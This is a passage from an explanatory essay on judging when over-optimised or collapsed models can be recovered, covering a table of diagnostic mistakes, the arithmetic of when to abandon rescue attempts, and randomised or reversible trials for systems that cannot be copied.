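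| Over-optimised | Converged on a good solution | Release the model | Users get a worse model than an earlier checkpoint |
| Over-optimised | Undertrained | Train further on the same score | Worse performance and a longer recovery |
| Over-optimised | Collapsed | Restore a checkpoint but keep the score | The same damage again |
| Recoverable | Irrecoverably collapsed | Discard the model | A new run, and whatever the old model had learned |
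| Irrecoverably collapsed | Recoverable | Keep trying remedies | Computing that could have paid for a new run |

With good checkpoints, most of these mistakes waste little more than computing time. Verma warns about the first because new settings usually just add noise on a task the model has already mastered. Releasing an over-optimised model is worse because it harms the people who use it. Training an over-optimised model further can also be serious if no early checkpoint survives, because in the two-option model the recovery time keeps growing after the score stops changing.

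Deciding to give up on a model takes much less evidence than showing it is irrecoverable. Suppose a rescue attempt uses a tenth of the compute of a new run, and a success makes the new run unnecessary. An attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is above 10%. If every recovery probability seems equally likely at first, the chance that the next attempt works after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which falls to 10% after eight failures. At that point the trainers can reasonably start again, although putting the recovery probability below 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 failures.

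### Systems that nobody can copy

A test on a government, a research community or a person has no untouched control, and if the test fails, its effects remain. This is only partly true of a language model that learns from its users, because its developers can copy the weights but not the users.

These effects can be severe for the misled learner. Suppose someone forces it to try B 70 times without first correcting the score. Each try makes B look worse, and together they multiply the odds against B by about 1.2 million. Ordinary training on a corrected score would then take about 1.2 million times as long to bring the learner back as it would have without the forced tries. If trainers had done this to a copy, they could delete the copy.

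Real interventions can backfire too. When Ran and colleagues gave hints to 41 searches for faster programs that had narrowed, 13 searches improved and nine got worse. Waiting isn't always safe either, since Dong's models became harder to teach over time.

For systems like these, it makes sense to start with measurements that barely affect the system, such as how quickly it recovers from small natural disturbances, or what people privately believe. A small, reversible trial in one part of the system can come next. For example, a research funder could pay one group to test a neglected method while the rest of the field carries on.

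If there are several similar systems, changing a randomly chosen subset leaves the rest as a control group. Suppose a funder changes the rules in five of ten fields, chosen at random, and only those five improve. If the change had no effect, the random choice would match the five improving fields only once in 252 times. This assumes that the fields don't influence each other, which is doubtful if researchers move between them.

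Hysteresis can make a treatment's effect last after the treatment stops, so switching the treatment on and off in a single system is an unreliable test of whether it works. In Khanh and Hoa's model with a sampling temperature of 0.9, raising the share of new data from 15% to 25% reverses a collapse, and the system stays diverse after the share returns to 15%. An observer who expected the benefit to disappear with the treatment would wrongly conclude that something else had caused the recovery.
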